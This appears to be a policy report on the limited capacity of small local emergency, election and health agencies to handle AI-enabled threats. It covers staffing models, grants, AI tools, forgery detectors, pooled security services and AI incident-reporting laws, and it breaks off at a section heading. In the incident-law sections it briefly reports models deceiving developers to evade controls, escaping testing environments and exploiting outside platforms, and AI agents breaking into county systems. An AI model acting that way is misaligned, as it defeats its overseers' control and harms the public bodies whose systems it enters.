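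Members of Parliament have since taken up part of the idea. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down AI systems or whole data centers. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed shutdown powers in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* but said that Britain also needed to depend less on foreign technology. His company would gain from that, but his point is sound, because a British order has no direct force over a model running on computers abroad.

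Shutting down a data center could itself create an emergency. The data center may host a city's dispatch software, a hospital's records or an election office's website, and local agencies would lose them without having had a say in the decision. Planners would need to know in advance which public services run in each data center, and local emergency managers would need a way to keep working during a shutdown.

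## How much new work a small agency can take on

The smallest offices often lack the time to take on new work, though researchers have studied this limit in terms of knowledge and money. A county needs someone to plan how it will keep working during a data center shutdown, attend the exercise, read warnings from an information sharing center and apply for the grant that might pay for more staff. Each task takes only a few hours, but a one-person office may not have them.

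### From companies to public agencies

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Part of their evidence came from psychology, including an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal. Brief exposure to a subject did little, because people needed repeated practice on related problems. By the same reasoning, a one-hour webinar on cloned voices will not do much for a clerk who has never looked into a suspicious call.

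Buying expertise only partly solves the problem. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that new technical staff take a long time to become useful because they must learn the organization's routines, needs and outside contacts, much of which nobody has written down. A newly hired analyst may establish that a recording is fake without knowing which county official has to approve the public denial. Useful knowledge also includes knowing who can help with which problem, so a clerk's verified contact list adds a little to an agency's absorptive capacity.

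They also described a trap they called lockout. A firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again, and starting again becomes more expensive each year. A town that has never employed anyone in computer security could fall into the same trap, since nobody there can understand the warnings that would show why it needs such a person.

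Absorptive capacity theory needed some adjustment for government, because public offices don't lose customers when they fail to learn, as companies do. *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment* concluded that the theory could help explain why some public organizations perform badly, and proposed hypotheses for others to test. In *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, Butler and Ferlie (2019) studied a police force and a local education partnership in England. They helped staff in both design a tool for mapping working relationships in a project, then followed its use. The ability to use new ideas grew gradually and depended on project managers with enough freedom to change the routines that stood in the way. The evidence is limited, because the study covered only two organizations and the researchers took part in the work. Both organizations also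 had middle managers to promote the tool, whereas in a one-person office the same person would have to promote it and do all the other work.

In writing about grants and foreign aid, the same term usually means the ability to spend money. *Do we have the right models for scaling up health services* describes concern in global health programs about whether poor countries can spend what donors give them, and links this ability to having enough staff and sound management. The European Court of Auditors' *Absorption of funds from the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2024) counts EU money as absorbed once the European Commission has paid it to a member state. By that definition, €213 billion had been absorbed by the end of 2023, but only about half of the money governments had received by October 2023 had reached its final recipients. The auditors' reasons for delays included inflation, unclear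 rules and difficulty recruiting staff to run the programs.

The two meanings can come apart. A county that buys security software and never opens it has absorbed the grant but not the technology.

### Grants that go unspent

If small staffs limit what agencies can use, some grant money should go unspent. The federal cybersecurity grants for state and local governments seem at first to show this. Congress authorized $600 million for the program's first two years. By August 2024, DHS had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025). GAO examined seven applicants, chosen mostly at random, and none had progress to report for 2023. They had either not yet proposed projects, in which case DHS held the money, or not spent it.

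Staffing was part of the reason. Eight of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble with their first applications, which officials blamed on inexperienced grants staff and turnover. One state lost the specialist who submitted its applications, and FEMA's system allowed only one submitter per state. A tribal nation told GAO in an earlier audit, *Federal Grants*, that it struggled to keep people who could write grant applications.

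But the program was also slow by design. Applicants had four years to spend each award, and in the first year DHS asked them mainly to form a committee and write a plan. Six of the nine also had trouble funding their required share of the cost, which is a shortage of money rather than staff.

The evidence from pandemic grants is also mixed. Route Fifty's *States Have Yet to Spend Hundreds of Millions of Federal Dollars* (2022) reported that Missouri's health department had spent none of its $35.6 million for reducing health disparities, and that California's had spent just over 10% of its $32.5 million. Health departments said they needed time to hire, but also cited slow state budget processes, the time it takes to set up work with nonprofits, and other federal money they were using first. California's department is one of the largest in the country, so a small staff cannot fully explain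 its slow spending.

Sometimes the funder causes the delay. Connecticut Public's *Where's our money?* (2025) reported that federal HIV grants that expired at the end of May 2025 were not renewed until late June. By then, the health commissioner in Charlotte, North Carolina, had already laid off staff, and he would have to hire and train replacements for any who did not come back. An accountant looking at the department's unspent money a year later might conclude that it had never needed the grant.

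Tennessee is the best counterexample. The state's chief information officer told a House subcommittee that Tennessee had allocated all of its roughly $21 million in cybersecurity grants and could have used several times as much (Darby 2026). Many of its local governments have no IT staff, so the state bought security software and managed services for them, covering almost 90,000 computers and other devices. It also trained more than 21,000 local employees. Darby was asking Congress for more money, and allocated funds have not necessarily been spent. Still, the case shows that a town can benefit from a grant it could not have managed itself if someone else manages it.

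There is plenty of demand for the money. Washington State received more than 200 applications for about $5.35 million in its last funding round, according to WaTech (2026), the state's technology agency. An equal split would come to less than $27,000 per application, too little to pay for one employee.

Unspent grants are weak evidence of how much work a small agency can take on. Money can go unspent because of slow funders, budget calendars or matching requirements as well as staff shortages, and the data leave out agencies that never applied. Calculating how many staff hours an office has is a more direct way to estimate its limits.

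### A one-person office

The calculation starts with spare time:

*spare hours per week = staff × hours per week × share of time not already committed*

An emergency manager who works alone for 40 hours a week, with 85% of that time committed to existing duties, has 6 hours left for new work (1 × 40 × 0.15). If checking a suspect message takes an average of 3 hours, the office can handle two a week. Only the staff size comes from a survey, Argonne National Laboratory's study, where the median was one. The 85% and the 3 hours are illustrative, because no survey of these agencies has measured either.

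An office that can handle two messages a week would not easily keep up with an average of 1.8. It could if messages arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly 3 hours, but they come in clusters, and some take ten minutes while others take two days. A busy week leaves a backlog, and staff cannot use spare time in a quiet week to get ahead, because they cannot check messages that have not arrived.

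Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for this. Call the average number of arrivals per week *a* and the number the office can handle *c*. If arrivals and handling times are both random in the simplest way (arrivals are independent of one another, and most jobs are short but a few are very long), then:

*average time from arrival to completion = 1 ÷ (c − a)*

Over a long period, the backlog must rise from any level to the next as often as it falls back. It rises at rate *a* and falls at rate *c*, so a backlog of any given size is *a*/*c* times as likely as a backlog one message smaller. Averaging over all possible sizes gives *a* ÷ (*c* − *a*) unfinished messages. Dividing this average by the arrival rate, *a*, gives the average time a message spends on the desk, 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*).

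If an office can handle two messages a week on average and receives one, the average delay is 1 ÷ (2 − 1), or one week. At 1.8 a week, the delay is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five weeks, with nine messages on hand on average. At two or more, the backlog grows without limit. Doubling the number of messages from 0.9 to 1.8 a week makes the delay more than five times as long. AI makes forgery easier, which raises the number of messages while the office stays the same size.

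### Changing the inputs

The exact figures are only as reliable as the assumptions, so it is worth trying different assumptions. Every row in this table except the last two describes one full-time employee.

| Office | Hours per message | Messages it can handle per week | Average time at 1 a week | Average time at 1.8 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% committed | 3 | 2.0 | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 80% committed | 3 | 2.7 | 0.6 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
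| 90% committed | 3 | 1.3 | 3 weeks | Backlog keeps growing |
| 85% committed | 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| 85% committed | 4 | 1.5 | 2 weeks | Backlog keeps growing |
| Half-time post, 85% committed | 3 | 1.0 | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |
| Two full-time staff, 85% committed | 3 | 4.0 | 0.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks |

The five-week figure falls to just over a week if the manager can drop two hours of other work, but the backlog grows without end if the manager takes on two more. An office this close to its limit cannot predict its delays, and that conclusion is more reliable than any number in the table. The half-time row is the closest match for the smallest election offices at their busiest.

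At the same workload per employee, small offices have longer delays than large ones. A two-person office receiving 3.6 messages a week would be as busy as the one-person office receiving 1.8, but its average delay would be about 2.6 weeks instead of five, because one employee can start on a new message while the other is working on a long one.

A clerk's knowledge affects how many hours each message takes. An experienced clerk might need two hours where a new one needs four, and at 1.8 messages a week, only the experienced clerk would keep up. AI tools could have a similar effect if they shorten the work.

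The formula exaggerates the delay in some respects. If every message took exactly 3 hours, the average delay would fall from five weeks to 2.75. The delay also takes more than a year to build up to the five-week average. An office that began a six-week election season with no backlog would have a backlog of about three messages by the end, and a new message would take about two weeks to finish, which is still too slow for a false message about polling places.

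A sensible manager would handle urgent messages first rather than strictly in order, and would drop her other duties in a real emergency. The model therefore describes a single crisis poorly. It describes a steady load better, because an office that puts off its grant reports every week will eventually lose the grant.

### Why spare time disappears

Spare hours are valuable in this model, but they look like idle time to a budget committee. They soon fill with the unrelated jobs that directors described to Argonne. HSToday's *Designing for Value*, an article by emergency managers about their own profession, says many managers accept such work to show that they are useful. This pushes the committed share of their time toward 100%.

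The HSToday article recommends that emergency managers give up some of their existing work. It cites research showing that people trying to improve a system rarely think of removing something unless prompted. It suggests that managers hand over tasks that another department already performs, and leave long-running problems such as homelessness to a permanent office once the situation is stable. In the model, giving up two hours of such work a week cuts the average delay by more than three-quarters at 1.8 messages a week, and it costs nothing. However, a manager who reports to a fire chief may not be free to refuse the work.

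### Adding people

Some threats require somebody to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each is away for six weeks a year on vacation, public holidays or sick leave, it takes about 4.75. Most local emergency management agencies have fewer permanent staff than that for all their work. Two people could cover the desk with alternating 12-hour shifts, but each would work 84 hours a week. NACCHO warned in a 2013 report that health department staff would burn out on such shifts in a long outbreak.

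Hiring is slow. One health official told NACCHO that it took about six months from submitting the paperwork to having the new employee in the office. In a small, unrepresentative sample of departments, 64% said that other obstacles would prevent them from staffing an emergency properly even if they had more money. The evidence is old, but the reasons (public advertising, civil service rules, and staffing levels that elected officials set once a year) remain. These can change, though. GAO reports that Maine fully met its need for public health nurses after it raised their pay and sped up hiring.

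At first, a new employee takes up staff time. Suppose training takes 10 hours of the manager's week for eight weeks. The one-person office had 6 spare hours a week, so it is 4 hours short before it looks at any messages. One message a week takes another 3 hours, which raises the shortfall to 7 hours a week and leaves the office 56 hours behind when training ends. After that, the two employees have 12 spare hours a week between them and new messages take 3, so clearing the backlog takes about six more weeks. Including six months of recruitment, the office would be better off about nine months after it received the money.

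These inputs are illustrative too. A new employee who takes over some routine work from the start would shorten the dip in capacity, and 5 hours of training a week would leave the manager one spare hour. But an office close to its limit would still lose capacity before gaining any, so extra staff need to start well before an emergency. A one-year grant would pay for only a few months of improvement.

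### When every neighbor needs help

Small agencies usually handle work beyond their capacity by borrowing people. Neighboring counties sign mutual aid agreements, and states lend each other staff and equipment through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. Borrowing staff, like sharing a malware analyst, works best when members need help at different times, as they usually do with floods and tornadoes.

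Suppose that ten counties each have one emergency manager with 6 spare hours a week. An AI-enabled incident takes 24 hours of work, and each county has a one-in-ten chance of an incident in any week. All of these numbers are invented. No county could handle an incident alone, but under a mutual aid agreement the ten would have 60 hours a week between them, enough for two incidents. If the incidents are unrelated, about 77% of them will happen in weeks with no more than two, so the group can usually handle them.

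If one attacker instead strikes all ten counties in the same week, one week in ten, the average number of incidents is the same. But that week the counties need 240 hours and have 60. No county has time to lend, so each has only its own 6 hours, and the agreement helps with none of the incidents.

Sharing findings can reduce the shortfall. If all ten counties receive the same forged recording, one analyst can examine it for everyone, and one lawyer can approve a correction that they all use. If 20 of each county's 24 hours of work can be shared this way, the total falls from 240 hours to 60 (20 once, plus 4 in each county), which is exactly what the pool can supply. But the managers would have to recognize quickly that they were facing the same attack, and divide the work rather than duplicate it.

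AI makes this harder, because an attacker can easily target each county with a different voice, story and piece of malicious code. If only 8 of the 24 hours of work are common to all the counties, the total is 168 hours, nearly three times what the counties have. They also have less time to organize. Darby said that attackers who once needed weeks or months can now move through a network in minutes or seconds, and that installing security patches monthly is no longer fast enough.

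Help from farther away would work better, provided that the attacker has not struck there too. After a flood, an emergency manager can find out within hours which counties are dry. But when the threat is a forged message or a software flaw, a state cannot be sure it will not need its own specialists the next morning, so it has good reason to keep them at home.

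## Trials of AI tools and shared services

Many emergency managers hope that AI can make up for staff they will never be able to hire, because one piece of software, unlike a specialist, can serve hundreds of counties at once. The other common suggestion is pooled services, in which a state or another large body employs specialists and small offices share them. Small offices already use both, and a few report large savings, but few of these claims are based on tests.

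### What is on sale

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that emergency managers could buy. RAND researchers compiled it between October 2025 and March 2026 by searching with language models, company databases and lists of conference exhibitors, then checked the results with software and human reviewers. The total overstates managers' options, because more than 40% of the products are general office products, such as translation services, that were not designed for emergencies. Of all the products, 53% support disaster response and only 12% support preparation, which takes up the largest share of local managers' time.

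| Feature | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Needs technical work to connect it to existing systems | 62% |
| Ready to use without any setup | 15% |
| Needs staff to keep supplying data | 44% |
| Stops working without a constant internet connection | 78% |
| Works fully offline | 10% |
| Works only alongside another product | 19% |
| Handles sensitive data, such as locations or health records | 94% |
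| Has a specific security concern, such as a past breach | 21% |

A one-person office would want a product that is ready to use and keeps working when the internet fails, but at most one in ten products meets both needs. Nearly nine in ten run on the seller's computers, so they can also fail when the county's connection is working, as Microsoft's email did in November. Only about a third of the companies advertise 24-hour technical help.

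Jensen and colleagues could not work out what most products cost. They searched company websites, government purchasing systems and the documents of city councils and county boards, but found too little to publish any figures. An emergency manager would have to ask each seller for a price. Price may not be the main obstacle, since a free product that needs a technician can be harder for a small office to adopt than a paid one that works immediately.

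The researchers also did not test how well any product in the catalog works, which is the most important question. Almost three-quarters of the products are in use at several sites or in many countries, but this shows only that customers bought them. Some of those customers are large companies with IT departments, whose experience is a poor guide to how well a product would work for a county.

### Hopes, savings and barriers

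RAND's study was part of an initiative by the Markle Foundation, a charity that wants to spread useful AI among emergency managers. Another partner, Aspen Digital, held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 governments, nonprofits and research bodies between December 2025 and March 2026. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) lists 40 uses that the participants considered promising. The most popular uses would help managers follow what is happening in a disaster, for example by combining reports from many sources or predicting which areas would need help next. The list also includes flagging misinformation and detecting computer security risks, though the initiative is mainly about natural disasters.

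A few participants described savings they had already made. One state official said an internal language model had cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from days to hours. One jurisdiction reduced its contract costs for a paperwork-heavy process by more than 90%. Another official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses language models at night to research the plans he works on during the day. Nobody outside these offices measured the savings, and people whose projects had failed were probably less likely to volunteer examples. But the claims are believable, since language models are good at summarizing and drafting documents. They also suggest that AI may help small offices most by saving time on routine paperwork, even if it doesn't help them detect forgeries.

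The participants also named barriers to adoption. Small offices choose technology mainly on cost, and buying it can take months or years, by which time the product has changed. Their existing systems often cannot exchange data. Many participants doubted that current models were accurate or would keep information private. Support departments such as IT had no time for new projects.

Greenberg and Anderson offer a remedy for each barrier, but many of the remedies require enough staff to carry them out. They suggest that operational and technical leaders write purchase requirements together, that experienced users train their colleagues, and that someone check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. A large city could do all of this, but a town where one person runs emergency management and a contractor looks after the computers has no colleagues to train and no technical leader to consult.

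Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research center, ran a similar project for the Department of Homeland Security. In spring 2025, it held exercises in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle with emergency managers, firefighters, police and others. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose cards describing what a tool could do, what it would look like and how people would control it, and combined them into an imagined product. Facilitators then asked how work would change if the product functioned perfectly, and how people might misuse it. The exercises produced descriptions of 13 tools, including one that writes public alerts and another that applies for grants. The descriptions are good evidence of what emergency managers want, but they do not show that the tools can be built.

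The project then turned to the use of language models in emergency operations. For a later report, also titled *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), specialists in AI and emergency management worked through two scenarios, an earthquake and a drone swarm attack. They considered each from the position of a well-staffed city and of a small rural office, and identified where an AI system would need data. Much of that data was in forms a model cannot read, such as paper notes and conversations. Barr and colleagues warn that people under stress go back to the tools they know, so an office that reserves its AI system for emergencies will probably not use it when one happens.

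### Warnings written by AI

Language models seem ideal for writing public warnings, which have to be written quickly and follow a known pattern. An effective alert gives its source, the hazard, the location, the time and advice on what to do, according to *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Jeannette Sutton's testimony to a House subcommittee (2025). Emergency managers often write in jargon or leave out details they assume everyone knows. A model can at least prompt them to include all five parts.

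*CrisiText* (2025) trained language models to write short warnings, typically with one sentence about the threat and one about how to respond. The models learned to describe the threat without help, but they struggled to give accurate advice unless they received FEMA's instructions. The study scored the messages by their similarity to a set of good examples and by asking another language model to judge them. Neither method shows whether residents would understand a message and act on it.

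Residents may also skip the official warning and ask a chatbot whether they are in danger. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested chatbots' answers by replaying 117 real cases, some with an active weather alert and some from quiet days.

When the model could not see official alerts, 26 of its 69 answers (38%) during an active alert wrongly implied that conditions were calm. Telling the model to admit that it could not see alerts did not help. It then gave 31 falsely reassuring answers out of 69, though the increase could be due to chance. Once the model received the alerts, it gave no falsely reassuring answers in 66 attempts with the full system or in 69 with a plain prompt. Zero failures in 66 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

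Supplying the alerts introduced false alarms. With a plain prompt, the model raised some alarm in 87.5% of the quiet-day cases, and people who hear a warning every day learn to ignore it. More careful instructions reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. A simple system could also accept test alerts as real.

These failures came mostly from missing information, so a more capable model would not necessarily avoid them. An assistant connected to official alerts could also help against a forged evacuation order by telling residents that no such order exists. But that works only if the county publishes every order through those alerts. If the sheriff announces a real evacuation on the radio and nobody enters it into the alert system, the assistant could tell people to stay where they are.

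Translation is another attractive use of AI, but it is harder to check. A clerk who speaks only English cannot tell whether a Vietnamese warning is accurate, or whether it sounds so odd that readers will take it for a scam. According to Texas Connect, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about AI-written emergency messages, then compared how people engaged with human-written and AI-written content. The researchers had trouble recruiting participants, partly because some communities trust institutions less, so the people who took part may be more receptive to official messages than their neighbors are, whether a person or AI wrote them.

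### Detectors of forged recordings

Popular chatbots are unreliable at detecting forgeries, but an office could buy a specialist detector. Developers train such a detector on many real and forged recordings to recognize the statistical traces that cloning software leaves. The detector scores each new recording, and the developer or the user sets the threshold for calling it a forgery. A lower threshold catches more forgeries but also mislabels more genuine recordings as forged.

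A detector's error rate depends on its threshold, the cloning software the forger used and the quality of the recording. A phone line removes part of the sound, possibly including the traces the detector looks for.

The value of a detector's result also depends on what share of the recordings are forged. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. Over an election season, offices across a state send in 1,000 suspicious recordings, of which 50 are forged. The detector flags 45 forgeries and 95 genuine recordings, so about two-thirds of the recordings it flags are genuine. An office that acted on the result alone could publicly dismiss real evidence of misconduct as fake. If half of the 1,000 recordings were forged, 90% of the flags would be correct.

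A second check makes flags much more reliable. If a forensic analyst with the same error rates as the detector examined the 140 flagged recordings, about 50 would remain flagged, and about four in five of those would be forgeries. This assumes that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but a bad phone line might cause both to err on the same recording. A state could employ such an analyst for all of its counties.

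Testing a seller's claims is too much work for a small office. Suppose a company says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 2% of genuine recordings, and a clerk tries it on 20 recordings she knows are genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% would still get all 20 right about one time in eight (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). To be 95% sure that the rate is below 2%, she would need to test about 150 genuine recordings with no false alarms. At ten minutes each to find, run and log, that is 25 hours of work, not counting tests on forgeries. If 50 counties each did this, it would take 1,250 hours in total, while one state office could do it once in 25 hours and share the result with all of them.

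### Who checks the tool

As with the detector, an office that buys an AI tool because it lacks a skill often needs that same skill to choose the tool, check its output and notice when it stops working. Barr and colleagues say that judging the quality of a language model's inputs and outputs takes expertise in statistics and computer science as well as in the subject. They advise emergency management organizations to hire staff with AI expertise, but most local agencies could not afford to.

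During Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a jet of high winds might threaten the coast. He wanted to draw attention to a real risk, but the graphic was inaccurate, and it took a meteorologist to notice, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026). Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but that experts think the practice is already widespread. A ban may therefore leave AI-generated material unchecked. Some officials at Aspen Digital's workshops said they or their staff used personal accounts, and several worried that less experienced colleagues would miss errors.

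Sellers do not make it easy for agencies to check AI tools. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of a language tool in use at a local US 911 center, argues that officials who buy such products for emergency services may not know about limitations that researchers take for granted. Sellers still rarely provide model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and how its developers tested it, although these have existed for years. Less than 1% of the products in RAND's catalog came with a claim that they followed either of the two main standards for governing AI. Security certificates were more common but did not guarantee safety, since some certified companies had also suffered breaches.

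The problem is much less serious when an office can check the result faster than it could do the work. A clerk can see at once whether an AI-written notice in English gives the right polling hours, but she has no quick way to check a translation, a wind forecast or a detector's score. The same test applies to health departments' tools for spotting outbreaks early. For a department with one nurse, the number of false alarms matters as much as how early the warnings come, because she has to investigate each one.

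A larger body can do some of the work of choosing and checking AI tools once for many offices. Jensen and colleagues recommend a national clearinghouse, similar to *Consumer Reports*, that would evaluate products and publish buying guides and model contracts. The National Research Council made a similar proposal for disaster technology in 2007, and nothing as prominent exists for AI products today. Aspen Digital's *AIDE Report AI for Disasters and Emergencies A Way Forward* (2026) also calls for trusted guidance, training and help with procurement.

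States could go further by supplying tools they have already tested. But in Argonne's survey, which closed in March 2025, only 3% of state emergency management agencies made AI tools available to local or tribal offices, the lowest share for any technology in the survey. States may have done more since then, but they are short of staff too.

Central testing can establish that an assistant handles weather alerts correctly, but not that a particular county enters its evacuation orders into the system the assistant reads. A mistake in a shared tool would also reach every office at once. Each office would still need someone who knows the local facts and can refuse to publish a message that looks wrong.

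### Pooled services

Pooling has gone furthest in computer security. California's state security teams use AI tools to monitor networks around the clock for state agencies, local governments, schools and special districts, according to Tim Miller, an executive at Dataminr, which sells AI monitoring services. He also describes a state center in New Jersey where analysts use AI to summarize long technical reports. Miller gives no results for either, and his company benefits when governments buy such products. Jenkins (2026) reported that security chiefs in 23 states were using generative AI in their work and that 21 more planned to within a year. Those numbers do not show whether the states detect intruders sooner.

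The most reliable figures, such as Tennessee's count of protected local computers, measure coverage. Coverage matters because even the best monitoring team can't help a town it doesn't protect. To show whether the protection works, a state would have to publish how long intruders go unnoticed on local networks before and after a town joins. It could also report how often a warning led someone to act.

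Paying for this helps states protect their own systems. Jenkins notes that some local governments and public colleges have access to those systems, so an intruder can get in through a poorly defended county.

A state team can act on a threat by itself if the town agrees in advance, while an information sharing center mostly sends warnings that the recipient must act on. A one-page agreement would let the state disconnect an infected computer at 3 a.m. without first reaching a local official for approval. The county attorney and the state could sign one without any knowledge of AI.

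Other kinds of pooling add less capacity. Mutual aid compacts only lend out existing staff, while a regional office adds one new specialist, whose cost several counties share.

Some universities run clinics in which supervised students check the computer security of local organizations for free. Election offices could use them, and in states that restrict private help with elections, a public university may be easier to accept than a company. Students who return in September can find weak passwords before a November vote, but that is too late for larger changes such as a new web address. Office staff also have to explain their systems to new students each year.

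AI companies and the federal government have also offered help. More than 100 senior public-sector technology officials attended Anthropic briefings in May 2026, and in June the company was about to announce a program to help governments use its Claude models to find and fix weaknesses, Jenkins reported. OpenAI had offered a limited preview of a cybersecurity model to organizations that protect critical infrastructure. An executive order told the secretary of homeland security to make it easier for state and local governments to get security tools. All of these were announcements, without figures on how many local agencies would receive anything. States had little time to wait. In June, Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, was working from experts' estimates that hackers would have access to the most advanced models within six to nine months.

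Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to a powerful model, had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. A county benefits indirectly if the flaws are in software it uses, the supplier issues a patch, and somebody installs it. The count does not show how many of these flaws have been fixed.

The project is less likely to find weaknesses that exist only in a county's own systems, such as an exposed access key or a reporting page that a contractor built years ago. To find those, someone has to run the tool on the county's systems, with the county's permission, and read the results. A state team could scan every county website this way in a few weeks. Each county would still have to pay whoever maintains its site to make the repairs.

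## What laws and proposals assume agencies can do

When an AI agent breaks into a county website, the company that runs the agent may know before the county or the state does. Several governments have therefore created reporting duties, which legally require AI companies to tell a named authority about serious incidents. The recipient agency is the public body that must receive these reports and act on them. A law's wording indicates what its drafters expected the recipient agency to do, and the agency's budget shows how many people it has to do it.

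| Measure | Start | Who receives reports | Company's deadline | Recipient's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Review reports and summarize them yearly |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State government | 72 hours | Oversee developers |
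| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 in the original act | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Take appropriate measures within 7 days |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 | EU AI Office | 2 days for the worst infrastructure disruption, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | None in the code |
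| US AI Action Plan | Published July 2025 | Nobody | None | Update federal response plans |

### Two posts and a portal in California

SB 53 covers the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days, and OES must review the report, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. OES must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

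If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, not only OES. Summaries of the law tend to miss this. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, lists both reporting deadlines under reports to OES, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the 24-hour rule as letting the state government respond rapidly. A company could comply by calling a county sheriff, who might not understand the warning and has no duty under this section to pass it on. The company's lawyers would probably call the state or the FBI as well, but the law doesn't require it.

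OES has built the reporting system the law required. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure portal at its cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Normally every three months, large developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed only two positions and $618,000 a year for OES to set up the reporting channels, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two positions are about 0.1 percent of the office's 1,914. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The comparison is a little unfair, because California has hundreds of cities and counties and only a handful of frontier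 developers. The written agenda for the committee's March meeting reports the administration's explanation that late amendments had kept OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. Legislators therefore voted for the duty without that estimate of what OES would need.

California proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for its Department of Justice to enforce SB 53, four times as many positions as it proposed for receiving the reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

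Staffing a desk around the clock takes almost five people, so two cannot do it. But OES already runs a state warning center day and night for other emergencies, and it could route urgent AI reports there at little cost.

For local agencies, what OES may do with a report matters as much as how quickly OES receives it. The law lets OES or the attorney general send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but does not list cities or counties. Reports are also exempt from public records requests. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But if an AI agent entered a county's system, the county would depend on OES deciding that the law allowed it to share the information.

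The form is not much help either, because it need not identify who is affected or what they should do. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

An agency cannot act on an incident that falls outside the legal definition. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found only one kind of critical safety incident in the law that requires no confirmed harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. An event like the Medicare break-in, in which nobody was hurt, would probably not qualify.

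*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Few of these incidents have to appear in the first yearly summary. The governor's advisers now want the state to broaden the reporting requirement.

Large losses can also fall below a legal threshold when they are spread across many victims. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to write malicious code and repairs cost 300 towns $4 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no town's loss would come near the threshold, and lawyers could argue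 for months about whether this was one incident or 300. European financial rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident in one country needs attention from others. The first step is to check whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls within an excluded field, such as military use. Three kinds of event then go straight to international coordination, even if no one has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. The remaining criteria are for grouping related incidents and then assessing the kind and severity of harm, whether it is spreading across borders,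 whether it is irreversible and whether a near miss has revealed a wider weakness.

The researchers applied the procedure to ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Local police and health officials would want to know about such a plot even if other governments had nothing to do. The researchers both designed the criteria and chose the incidents, and nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved attention, so the exercise can show how a rule fails but not how often.

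Better triggers would not be enough, because a trigger depends on a definition of harm, and someone must have the data to tell whether that definition is met. An AI company may know that a user got help with a pathogen but not whether anyone later fell ill, while a health department knows about the patients but not the conversation. A rule that applies only when one of them has both pieces of information will never be triggered.

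Most local incidents would not meet criteria meant for national governments. A forged call about two polling places would fall below every threshold for severity and spread. It would qualify only if someone noticed that the same forgery had reached many counties, which is a job for a state election office or an information sharing center.

### New York and the European Union

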